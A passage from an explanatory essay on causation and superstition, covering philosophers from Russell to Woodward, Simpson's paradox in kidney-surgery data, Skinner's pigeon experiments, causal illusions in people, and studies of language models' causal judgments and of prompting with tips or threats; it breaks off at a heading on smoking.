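The physicist David Deutsch puts more weight on explanation. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he adapts Bertrand Russell's story of a chicken that expects to be fed every day until the farmer wrings its neck. If the farmer starts bringing more food, the chicken could conclude that he has grown kinder or that he is fattening it for slaughter, and its past meals fit both conclusions. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. A curse on the oysters is easy to vary, since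 it could explain why the cousin fell ill or why she stayed well. If bacteria in the raw oysters made people ill, cooking the same batch thoroughly should have made it safe.

Popper and Deutsch are right that observations do not provide their own hypotheses. The table has columns for dishes because someone already suspected the food. An inductivist can accept this and still ask why we should act on a theory that has survived its tests.

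The philosopher Wesley Salmon pressed this question in 1981. Suppose a diner is deciding whether to eat oysters from the same batch tonight. Popper can say that the theory "these oysters are safe" has failed, but that is a fact about the past. If past tests give no reason to expect anything about tonight, the diner has no reason to avoid the oysters. Popper would also refuse them, which makes it hard to accept his concession in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that although it is rational to act on the best-tested theory, we have no good reason to expect it to succeed.

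Deutsch's better reply is that a theory in which the oysters were harmful yesterday but are safe tonight is a bad explanation unless it includes a reason for the change. But this helps the diner only if the world does not change without a reason, which is the unproved assumption Hume identified.

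## Is belief in causes itself a superstition?

Hume traced the idea of causal necessity to our own expectations, but he still offered rules for finding causes. Several later writers argued that scientists should stop looking for causes, or stop believing in them. They thought believing in a hidden power behind a correlation was more superstitious than relying on the correlation itself.

### From hidden causes to correlations

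The French philosopher Auguste Comte took the mildest position in his *Course of Positive Philosophy*, which he began publishing in 1830. He thought every branch of knowledge goes through three stages. People first explain events by gods, then by abstract powers such as a vital force. Finally they stop searching for causes and look for laws, meaning constant relations among observable things. His model was Newton's law of gravitation, which astronomers use to calculate the planets' motions without knowing what attraction is. Comte denied that we can know first causes, purposes or the inner nature of things, but he did not doubt the laws. He thought they gave us all we need to act, because they let us predict events.

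In *The Science of Mechanics* (1883), the physicist Ernst Mach denied that nature contains causes and effects. He argued that everything happens only once, in circumstances that never exactly recur. When we say that A always produces B, we ignore the differences between occasions, which helps us remember many facts at once. Mach wanted scientists to use mathematical functions to describe how quantities depend on one another. At a fixed temperature, for example, a gas at half the volume has twice the pressure. We can calculate the pressure from the volume or the volume from the pressure without treating either as the cause.

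In *The grammar of science*, Karl Pearson (1911) called the category of cause and effect a "fetish" of modern science. He argued that a physicist looking for the causes of an event picks a few important ones from a list that could extend to the whole universe. Because the physicist leaves out the rest, no two experiments give exactly the same result, even with perfect instruments. Pearson concluded that we only ever find correlation, which ranges from none to perfect. He considered causation the limit of perfect correlation, which nobody observes, and therefore denied that it is a different kind of relation.

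But two things can be strongly correlated without either causing the other, as when two good barometers in the same room agree almost perfectly. A cause and its effect can also be related without being strongly correlated. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, although most smokers never get it.

### What Russell denied

Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. He wrote that the law of causality survives, "like the monarchy, only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm". By the law of causality he meant the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. He argued against it as follows:

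1. A cause cannot be immediately next to its effect in time, because there are always further moments between any two moments. So some time must pass between them.
2. Something can go wrong in that time. If I put a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake may upset the machine before the ticket comes out.
3. To guarantee the ticket, we would have to include the surroundings in the cause. But the more of them we include, the less likely it is that the same cause will ever occur again.

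The principle is therefore either unreliable or useless. Russell also thought that successful sciences do not use it. People first notice that unsupported bodies fall. Then they find that the speed of the fall depends on the shape of the body and the density of the air, and later that latitude and altitude matter too. An equation stays the same as these conditions vary. The equations of gravitation let an astronomer who knows the positions of the planets at two moments calculate their positions at any earlier or later moment. The future therefore determines the past in exactly the same sense that the past determines the future. Russell thought we imagine that causes compel their effects because we compare causes with our own will.

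Russell accepted that there are useful regularities. If stones have always broken windows, they will probably go on doing so, and he was willing to call the earlier event the cause. In this weak sense, striking a match causes it to light, even though damp matches fail. He also accepted that, in the same sense, night causes day.

By this standard, a falling barometer would cause storms if storms followed it often enough, even though pushing the needle down does not produce a storm.

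### Wittgenstein's definition of superstition

Wittgenstein made an even broader accusation. He wrote to his translator, C. K. Ogden, that he meant superstition is nothing else than belief in the causal nexus, not that this belief is one superstition among others.

Wittgenstein's reason came from his account of logic. In the *Tractatus*, one proposition follows from another only if its sense is already contained in the other. "A storm will come" is not contained in "the pressure is falling", so we cannot deduce the storm. Wittgenstein recognised no necessity except logical necessity, so he regarded even tomorrow's sunrise as a hypothesis. We assume the simplest law that fits our experience, but he thought this habit had only a psychological basis.

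He did not object to causal laws in physics. He compared a theory such as Newton's mechanics to a fine net laid over a white surface with black spots. We can describe any pattern of spots by saying which squares of the net are black, so we learn nothing about the surface from the fact that a net works. We do learn something about it when one net gives a simpler description than another.

Wittgenstein was right that nobody can deduce a storm from a pressure reading. But his definition doesn't help us decide between a charm and a medicine, because they differ in the evidence for them, which the definition leaves out. By his definition, a doctor who thinks a tested drug must work is superstitious, and a man who merely expects his charm to work is not.

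### Why buying insurance does not lengthen your life

In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright answered Russell by citing a letter from her insurer, TIAA, which covered college teachers. TIAA wrote that its policyholders lived longer on average than people insured by companies that served the general public, but acknowledged that buying a policy would not make her live longer.

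Cartwright agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causal laws from laws of association, which describe only how often things go together. But she rejected his view that we could manage without causal laws. Stopping smoking is an effective way to live longer, and buying a TIAA life insurance policy is not. This difference does not depend on anyone's theories or wishes. Yet both non-smokers and policyholders live longer than average, so a higher probability of a long life cannot explain why only one of the strategies works.

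She proposed that C causes E if and only if C makes E more likely in every situation where all the other causes of E are held fixed. To test the insurance policy, we would compare policyholders with people who don't hold the policy but match them in job, income, health and everything else that affects length of life. She did not offer this as a definition of "cause", because the word appears on both sides of the "if and only if".

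Cartwright argued that we can't avoid having to know what the other causes are by holding everything fixed. Her example was a dispute about graduate admissions at Berkeley. Critics accused the university of discrimination because it admitted a smaller proportion of women than of men. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues then compared applicants within each of 85 departments. In most departments women did about as well as men, and in some they did better. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

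If the difference had disappeared when the researchers divided applicants by how well they could roller-skate, nobody would have accepted that as a defence. Applying to a crowded department makes rejection more likely, but being good at roller-skating presumably does not. Cartwright concluded that we need to know some causes before we can tell which comparisons to make.

### Which kidney operation works better?

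A medical example shows how much depends on the choice. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, and a newer shock-wave treatment, counted a treatment as successful if after three months the kidney stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, succeeded in 289 of 350. *Confounding*, an essay about the case, divides the same patients by the size of their stones:

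| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| B: keyhole surgery | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Keyhole surgery did better overall, but open surgery did better for both small and large stones. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because doctors tended to keep open surgery for difficult cases. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with less than a quarter of the keyhole patients.

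A fairer comparison asks how each operation would have done if all 700 patients had undergone it. The adjustment formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z),

where x is the treatment, y is success, z is the size of the stone, and Σ means adding up over the possible sizes. The calculation that gave 16% for pushing the barometer needle used the same formula, with air pressure as z. There were 357 patients with small stones (51%) and 343 with large ones (49%).

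- Open surgery: 93.1% × 0.51 + 73.0% × 0.49 = about 83%
- Keyhole surgery: 86.7% × 0.51 + 68.8% × 0.49 = about 78%

The adjustment almost exactly swaps the two totals. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same formula to these data and also puts open surgery ahead.

This is weak evidence that open surgery was better. With this many patients, the adjusted difference of five percentage points has a margin of error of about seven points. Other confounders may also have made the adjusted rates wrong. *Confounding* gives the example of an experienced surgeon, whose availability could affect both the choice of operation and its result. Even a better success rate would not settle which operation to choose, because open surgery carries a greater risk of complications.

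### When adjusting gives the wrong answer

Suppose the same numbers come from a different study. Researchers toss a coin to decide whether each of 700 patients gets drug A or drug B, and "success" means the patient avoids a stroke. The columns now show whether the patient's blood pressure was normal or high a year after treatment began, instead of whether the stones were small or large.

| Drug | Normal pressure after a year | High pressure after a year | All patients |
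|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 87 avoid a stroke | 192 of 263 | 273 of 350 |
| B | 234 of 270 avoid a stroke | 55 of 80 | 289 of 350 |

Drug B has brought far more people's blood pressure down to normal, which is one way of preventing strokes. The formula calculates how the drugs would compare if they had left equal numbers of patients with high blood pressure. That removes drug B's main benefit and makes drug A look better. The totals are the right comparison here, because the coin toss already made the groups comparable.

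The arithmetic is identical in the two studies, so we cannot tell from the numbers whether to adjust. We have to know that stone size influenced the choice of operation and that the drug influenced blood pressure. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, attribute such reversals to an overlooked confounder that is unevenly spread between the groups. This fits the kidney stone study, but the reversal also occurs in the drug study, where blood pressure is a result of the treatment rather than a confounder.

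The same problem affects the Berkeley case. Cartwright's principle rules out holding fixed anything that the supposed cause brings about. If being a woman influenced where people applied, for instance because teachers steered women towards crowded departments, then dividing applicants by department hides part of its effect on admission. The comparison can still help show whether each department treated its applicants equally, which is a narrower question.

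### Does adjustment only use more correlations?

A follower of Pearson can reasonably reply that every number in the adjustment formula is a frequency that someone can count without mentioning causes. On this view, the kidney stone example shows that we should use three correlations instead of one. According to Bonovas and Piovani, Pearson was the first to point out such a reversal, in 1899.

*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* shows that three correlation coefficients are enough to produce the reversal. Keyhole surgery correlates with success at 0.06, small stones correlate with success at 0.20, and keyhole surgery correlates with small stones at 0.52. If stone size were the only reason for keyhole surgery's better record, we would expect a correlation between keyhole surgery and success of about 0.20 × 0.52, or 0.10. The actual correlation is only 0.06, so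 once we allow for stone size, keyhole surgery goes with slightly less success.

That calculation would give the same answer for the drug study, where following it would mean taking the wrong drug. The Pearsonian can reply that we should adjust only for things that came before the treatment. This rule excludes blood pressure, and applying it requires knowing only when things happened. But the rule can fail. Suppose anxious patients ask for keyhole surgery, patients with weak kidneys recover badly, and both groups tend to have been in hospital often. Among frequent hospital visitors, someone who isn't anxious probably has weak kidneys. If we divide patients by their past visits, open surgery will look worse than it is, even if the undivided comparison was fair.

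As a last resort, the Pearsonian can ask how anyone learned that stone size affects a doctor's choice, or that a drug lowers blood pressure. Presumably someone noticed that the two went together, perhaps in an experiment, and the result of an experiment is also a correlation. This seems right. Cartwright's argument shows that we need to treat some correlations differently from others, not that we have a source of causal knowledge apart from experience. The correlation between treatment and recovery is a better guide to action when a coin toss decides who gets the treatment than when a doctor does. Someone who takes account of how patients came to receive their treatments is using the idea of a cause, whether or not they use the word.

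### Causes without hidden powers

The philosopher James Woodward developed an account of causation around this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On the simplest version, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in some background circumstances. Woodward calls X a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if changing X would still change Y while other interventions held the rest of the set fixed. If drug B in the drug study prevented strokes only by lowering blood pressure, it would be a cause of avoiding a stroke, but not a direct cause relative to a set of variables that included blood pressure.

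The intervention only has to be possible in principle, so the moon still counts as a cause of the tides. The relationship also doesn't have to hold in all circumstances. Inserting a penny causes the machine to produce a ticket if it makes the difference under ordinary conditions, even though an earthquake could prevent the ticket from coming out. Woodward thinks causal relationships can be more or less stable. *Confounding* relies on such stability when it assumes that each operation's success rate for patients in a given condition would stay the same if doctors chose operations by coin toss.

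Critics object that the account is circular, because an intervention is a kind of cause. Woodward accepts that he has not defined causation in terms of something else. But researchers can still test a particular causal claim without already knowing whether it is true. To find out whether open surgery removes stones more often than keyhole surgery, they need to know that the coin toss decides the operation and affects the kidneys in no other way.

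This also answers Wittgenstein's accusation. A surgeon who believes that an operation works can mean that fewer patients would recover without it. She need not believe that the operation makes recovery logically necessary or that an invisible bond connects the two. Her belief may be false, but she can test it and revise it.

### How much of Russell's argument about physics survives?

Russell was right that science does not need the principle "same cause, same effect". He also had a strong argument that the basic equations of gravitation do not mark one event as the cause of another. Because these equations work equally well forward and backward in time, he accepted that "if our present wishes were different, the past would be different".

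People plan actions to change the future, not the past. Engineers who fire a space probe's engine, for example, expect to change its later path. They can calculate the new path from the equations Russell had in mind, but only if they treat the engine's thrust as a change from outside and keep the probe's earlier path as it was. Russell's claim that there are no causes therefore doesn't follow from the form of the equations. Physicists also use causal language when they explain such changes. Cartwright quotes Einstein and Leopold Infeld's statement that the action of an external force "changes the velocity".

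An intervention on the whole universe is harder to make sense of, because nothing lies outside it. Russell's argument still has force here. If causes depend on possible interventions, they may belong only to descriptions of parts of the world, and a complete description of its basic physics might not include them. PhilPapers' *causal eliminativism* reports that Russell later became more accepting of causal terms in science, and that philosophers now called neo-Russellians think causation exists but isn't fundamental.

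Russell called a system "practically isolated" if nothing that actually happens elsewhere disturbs it by more than a stated margin. He allowed that one kind of event may always follow another within such a system, and he considered it lucky when this happens. Doctors and engineers depend on such regularities, and a randomised trial is one way to test for them.

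## How do animals, people and language models come to see causes in coincidences?

Animals never run randomised trials, and people seldom do, so both rely mostly on which events they have seen occur together. Leibniz's dog was right to fear the stick, because the stick had hurt it. Psychologists have studied what animals and people learn when an action and a reward coincide only by chance, and researchers have recently run similar experiments on language models.

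### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described what eight hungry pigeons did when a clock controlled their food. He kept each bird at 75% of its normal weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. At regular intervals, usually every 15 seconds, a food hopper swung into reach for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

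Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and the sixth made brushing movements towards the floor.

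Skinner thought accidental rewards had produced these habits. A bird happens to be turning when the food arrives, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the food next arrives. This would explain why the birds had different habits, since each began with a different coincidence. He then fed one bird once a minute, and it took to hopping from its right foot to its left. When he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it stopped. The hopping returned when he restarted the food. But after he stopped and restarted the food again, the bird walked around the cage instead.

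Skinner wrote that the pigeon behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its movements and the food. He compared it to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who twists his arm after letting go of the ball.

### Was accidental reward the explanation?

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Four of their six pigeons received food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged eight seconds. The other two had to peck a key to get food.

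Staddon and Simmelhag found two kinds of behaviour. Soon after a feeding, when no more food was due, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or pecked the floor, and these activities varied from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, all four birds that got free food eventually pecked at the wall around the food opening. The birds that had to peck for their food behaved in much the same way. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of the rituals Skinner described were activities of the early kind. Those activities hardly ever coincided with food, so accidental reward could not have contributed much to them.

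The start of the pecking is even harder to explain by accidental reward. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so they were usually doing that when food came. Accidental reward should have strengthened this habit, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, after about 450 feedings, although it had not pecked the wall in any earlier session. Staddon and Simmelhag pointed out that pigeons peck when they are given food, so a pigeon that expects food may start pecking early, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before they were fed. They did not think this explained every case.

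In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) found problems with both accounts. The four pigeons in their first experiment behaved almost identically within two days, whereas accidental rewards should have produced different behaviour in each bird. But none pecked the wall. They bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped the wall with their breasts. When the experimenters moved the food hopper to the middle of the floor of a large chamber, pigeons circled it as if foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding sets off behaviour that pigeons normally use to find food, and that its form depends on the surroundings. Deliberate rewards could change this behaviour, but only within limits.

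Skinner stood by his observation. In *Upon Further Reflection* he recalled repeating it many times, often in lectures, and wrote that the pigeon soon shows "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography", meaning that nobody can predict its movements. The later experimenters have better evidence, because they recorded all the birds' behaviour in set categories and over many more sessions, though accidental reward may still influence the details.

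The pigeons had also learned a real correlation between time and food, and they began pecking shortly before food was due. On the varying schedules, one gap between feedings was 21 seconds and the rest were 13 seconds or shorter, so food never came between 13 and 21 seconds after the last feeding. Two birds pecked slightly less during that time. Nothing in the pigeons' behaviour shows that they thought the pecking brought the food. According to Inside Science, the psychologist Peter Killeen found in the 1970s that pigeons could tell outcomes they had caused from random ones about as well as people could.

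### Measuring whether a cause makes a difference

*Contingency* is the rate of an outcome with the supposed cause minus its rate without it. Psychologists write it as

Δp = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause).

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give an example with 200 patients:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
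|---|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Did not take it | 40 | 60 | 40% |

Here Δp = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0, because people recovered just as often without the pill as with it. The forty people who took it and got better could still all sincerely recommend it. The Greek Empiricists' grades of frequency used only the top row of this table.

Contingency measures correlation, so confounders can distort it, as stone size did in the comparison of kidney operations. Psychologists avoid this in the laboratory by fixing in advance how often patients recover with and without the pill. If the two rates are equal, the right conclusion is that the data give no sign that the pill works.

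### When people see an effect that is not there

A *causal illusion* is the judgement that one event causes another when the second happens just as often without the first. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015) reviewed 20 years of their own experiments in *Illusions of causality*. In a typical experiment, a volunteer plays a doctor and sees the records of 40 or 50 invented patients, one at a time, showing whether each took a drug and whether each recovered. The volunteer then rates the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). Volunteers often rate a drug well above zero even when patients recovered just as often without it.

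The illusion is stronger when recovery is common, and also when many patients take the drug. An invented group of 160 patients shows what these conditions have in common:

| Patients who take the drug | Recovery rate, with or without it | Patients who take it and recover |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 10 |
| 40 | 75% | 30 |
| 120 | 25% | 30 |
| 120 | 75% | 90 |

The drug is useless in every row, but the last row has nine times as many apparent successes as the first. People give these coincidences more weight than the other cases. Matute and colleagues think this helps explain why many Americans use alternative medicine for back pain, which often goes away by itself, but rarely use it for conditions that don't.

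A useless remedy is especially likely to mislead people if it is harmless. In one experiment, volunteers decided which patients should receive a useless drug. Some volunteers saw side effects in every patient they treated, while others saw none. Those who saw none gave the drug more often and believed more strongly that it worked. They therefore saw fewer untreated patients and had less chance to notice that those patients recovered too.

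To test whether people fall for the illusion because they want their own treatment to work, the researchers let some volunteers choose whom to treat and had others watch the same sequence of cases. Both groups showed similar illusions. This matters for language models because it means a learner can go wrong just by reading other people's records.

Volunteers did much better when experimenters told them to find out whether their action had an effect and to act on only about half of the occasions. They were essentially using Mill's method of difference. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* (2024) reports that teaching people about scientific method helps somewhat.

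Some people are more prone to causal illusions than others. *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs* (2022) describes an experiment by Griffiths and colleagues in which a bulb lit up about 60% of the time whether or not a volunteer pressed a switch. People who held more superstitious beliefs thought the switch had more effect, although everyone had been told to press it on about half of the trials. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* (2015) found that believers chose to see a less balanced set of cases and developed stronger illusions than nonbelievers. Both findings are correlations. A tendency to causal illusions may make people superstitious, or superstitious people may approach the task differently.

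### Does learning by association produce the illusion?

Matute and colleagues also simulated the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simple model of how animals learn associations. The rule gives one number to the drug and another to the background, meaning everything that is always present. It predicts recovery by adding the numbers for whatever is present. After each patient, it compares the prediction with the result (1 for recovery, 0 for no recovery) and changes the numbers to reduce the error. With their settings, the drug's number moves by 24% of the error and the background's by 8%.

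Suppose both numbers start at zero and four patients arrive:

1. The first takes the drug and recovers. The error is 1, so the drug rises to 0.24 and the background to 0.08.
2. The second does the same. The prediction was 0.32, so the error is 0.68. The drug rises to 0.40 and the background to 0.13.
3. The third recovers without the drug. Only the background changes, and it rises to 0.20.
4. The fourth takes the drug and does not recover. The prediction was 0.61, so the drug falls to 0.26 and the background to 0.16.

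Recoveries without the drug raise the background's number, so less is left to attribute to the drug. After enough patients, the drug's number settles near zero, the correct value. This takes longest when both the drug and recovery are common, which is also when people have the strongest illusions.

So a system that learns only associations can have the illusion at first and then lose it after seeing enough patients, including enough who did not take the drug. People may need to see more patients than they do in a laboratory session, since volunteers still showed the illusion after 100.

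### When acting on a false association pays

In 2009 the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko used a simple model to ask when natural selection would favour such mistakes. Inside Science describes their comparison of superstition to a good bet, with the example of a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass. In the simplest version, responding pays if

p × b > c,

where p is the probability that the rustle is a cat, b is the benefit of fleeing when there is one, and c is the cost of fleeing.

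Suppose the mouse loses one unit of food each time it flees, and escaping a cat is worth 100 units. The mouse should flee if cats cause more than 1% of rustles. If they cause 5%, the mouse loses 100 units and gains 500 by fleeing from 100 rustles, although it is wrong 95 times.

In the model, an animal can also benefit from acting on an association that is never true. Suppose wind in the trees makes a similar noise that never means a cat. If the mouse cannot tell the two noises apart and hears three rustles from the trees for every one from the grass, cats cause 1.25% of all the rustles, and the mouse still does better to flee from every one. If the trees rustle nine times as often as the grass, cats cause only 0.5%, and the mouse does better to ignore every rustle.

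This explains why an animal might act on a weak association, but the animal need not believe the association to act on it. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The mouse could become superstitious if it always ran before seeing what had made the noise, because it would never learn that the trees were harmless. The argument also depends on how harmful it is to be wrong. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* suggests that rituals for rain may have helped early farmers persevere with their crops. Taking a useless pill is much riskier when it replaces one that works.

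### Language models as judges of a useless drug

Researchers can give the drug experiment to a language model by writing out the patients' records as text. Carro and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of 20 to 100 records, all with zero contingency, and asked three models to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The mean rating was 75.7 from GPT-4o-mini, 40.5 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-mini never answered zero, while Claude did 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%.

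The test made it difficult for models to answer zero. The prompt labelled 50 "quite effective", so most of the scale stood for some degree of success. The models also had to reply with only a number, so they could not do any of the three things that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) requires of a cautious answer: acknowledge that the evidence is insufficient, identify what stands in the way of a causal conclusion and propose further checks.

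Zero was not always the best estimate either, but the reasons for answering higher do not come close to justifying an average of 76. In the example that Carro and colleagues print, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of 6 untreated ones, and six untreated patients are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Some of the records also concerned drugs that do work, such as paracetamol for fever, so background knowledge could justify a rating above zero. But the models gave slightly higher ratings to invented and unnamed treatments, for which no such knowledge was available.

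People also mistake coincidences for causes, and nobody infers that they have no understanding of causes. The same mistake in language models therefore does not support the view that they repeat causal language without understanding it, although Carro and colleagues conclude that it does. Their experiment included no human volunteers, so it cannot show whether the models did better or worse than people would have on the same records. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers did not try letting them work through the figures before answering.

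### Nine models compared with people

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as language models on three tasks. About 100 people did each task, and each of nine models did each task 100 times.

In one task, participants read 39 statements about animals from two communities and then chose which community they wanted a teammate from. The larger community had 18 good acts and eight bad, and the smaller had nine good and four bad, so 69% of the acts were good in both. In another task, participants chose between two companies, one with 16 good reports and eight bad, the other with eight good and four bad.

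In the remaining task, participants read two stories and rated how likely two events were to be connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one story, a worker's boss and a colleague exchange an unusual number of emails the day before the worker is refused a promotion.

| | Chose the smaller community | Chose the smaller company | Mean rating of the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
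| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |

Mai and colleagues treat an even split between the two groups as unbiased, because the proportions are the same in both. They conclude that most of the models show a stronger bias toward illusory patterns than people do.

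However, an even split is not what a rational chooser would produce. Suppose I start with no idea how often members of either community behave well, and treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The standard way to calculate the chance that the next act will be good is to add one to the number of good acts and two to the total:

- Larger community: (18 + 1) / (26 + 2) = 19/28, or 67.9%
- Smaller community: (9 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 10/15, or 66.7%

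The larger community is a slightly better bet because there is more evidence that its members usually behave well. Someone who always took the better bet would choose it every time. GPT-4o chose it 95% of the time, so its choices don't prove an illusion, and neither does the difference between its choices and people's.

Other starting assumptions can reverse the answer. If I expected animals to behave well 90% of the time, and gave this expectation as much weight as ten observed acts, I would estimate 27/36 (75%) for the larger community and 18/23 (78%) for the smaller. We cannot tell from the choice alone whether someone has misread the evidence. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes recent arguments that illusory correlation in people is not necessarily irrational either.

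Mai and colleagues ran further tests on four of the models that partly answer this objection. In one, the larger community had 16 good acts and eight bad, a worse record than the smaller community's nine and four. If we assume that all rates are equally likely, the smaller community is now the better choice, by 66.7% to 65.4%. Yet GPT-4o chose it only 22% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 31%.

This is better evidence that the models give too much weight to the number of statements, but it is not conclusive. A chooser who expected good and bad acts to be equally common, and gave that expectation the weight of ten acts, would still slightly prefer the larger community, expecting 61.8% of its acts to be good, compared with 60.9% for the smaller one. The wording of the statements also somewhat affected the choices. When both communities had the same number of good and bad acts, GPT-4o chose the one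 that had originally been smaller 37% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 41% of the time.

A more direct test would be to ask participants to estimate the proportion of good acts in each community. The models can use proportions to some extent, since all four usually chose the community with the better record when the communities were equal in size.

The stories have a similar difficulty, since nobody knows the right rating. In the second story, the families of three rival company owners visit the same guesthouse, and later all three companies raise their prices sharply. Someone who suspects a price-fixing agreement has some reason to. The models also responded to evidence, since the four models' average ratings fell to between 2.5 and 2.7 when the promotion decision came before the emails and the pricing decisions came before the visits.

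But GPT-5.2 gave the original stories 6.24 and versions in which records proved the connection 6.98, so it scored a suspected connection almost as high as a documented one. This comparison does not depend on where the neutral point lies, so it is the strongest sign in the study that a model was overconfident about causes.

Mai and colleagues also looked for the source of the effect inside three of the open models. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into components people can try to interpret. Adjusting ten selected components in Llama 8B raised its choice of the smaller community from 17% to 35%. Adjusting ten components chosen at random raised it to 29%, so much of the change was not specific to the components they had identified.

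The newest model in the study, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Other work suggests that models do not all err in the same direction. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested lacked the typical human biases in judging the causes of a shared effect. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that models trained to be safe make the opposite mistake and reject real causal links.

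How a model gathers evidence also affects how well it identifies causes. In one task in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models had to work out which objects set off a machine. Models with less confirmation bias, the habit of running tests that fit one's current guess, solved it more often. An intervention designed to reduce the bias also helped models that reason before answering succeed more often. Like the volunteers who held back their drug on half of the occasions, the models learned more when they looked for cases that could prove them wrong.

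### Tips, threats and other prompting rituals

People who use language models have developed rituals of their own. Some promise the model a tip, tell it their career depends on the answer, or threaten it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that models tend to do better if you threaten them.

These habits arise when the outcome and the supposed cause are both common, the same conditions that produce the strongest illusions in the laboratory. A good model usually gives a good answer anyway, and someone who believes in tipping offers a tip in every prompt. If the model answers 80% of questions correctly with or without a tip, a user who offers one 20 times will see about 16 successes. The user can't tell whether the tips helped unless they also ask some questions without one.

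Even a user who makes the comparison may not ask enough questions. Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a small improvement is hard to tell from luck. A user would need to ask about 900 questions with the tip and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 80% to 85%.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested whether offers and threats affect models' answers in a 2025 report called *I'll pay you or I'll kill you, but will you care?* They gave models difficult multiple-choice questions, including graduate-level science, with and without an offer or threat. The offers included tips of a thousand dollars and a trillion dollars, and one of the threats was to kick a puppy. In general, neither tips nor threats significantly changed the overall score.

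They did change the answers to some individual questions, improving some and worsening others, and the researchers could not tell in advance which would happen. This helps explain why the rituals survive. A user who adds a threat and sees a wrong answer become right may have seen a real effect of the wording on that question, but it is a mistake to expect the same threat to help with the next one.

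Some of these phrases have a measurable effect, so users cannot dismiss them all as superstition. When Mai and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prompts, the average gap between how often models and people chose the smaller community shrank from 31 percentage points to 20. The Wharton experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and questions with a single right answer, so offering a tip might still affect a newer model, or the length and style of an essay. To find out, a user can toss a coin before each prompt to decide whether to offer a tip, and have someone who has not seen the prompts judge the answers.

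## Must a correlation have a known mechanism before it counts as knowledge?

A user who tosses a coin before each prompt to decide whether to offer the model a tip can learn whether tipping works without knowing why. Many doctors and philosophers also want a mechanism before they accept a causal claim. Smoking is a hard case for them because in the 1950s nobody could explain in detail how smoke caused lung cancer, and nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for 30 years.

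### The figures on smoking

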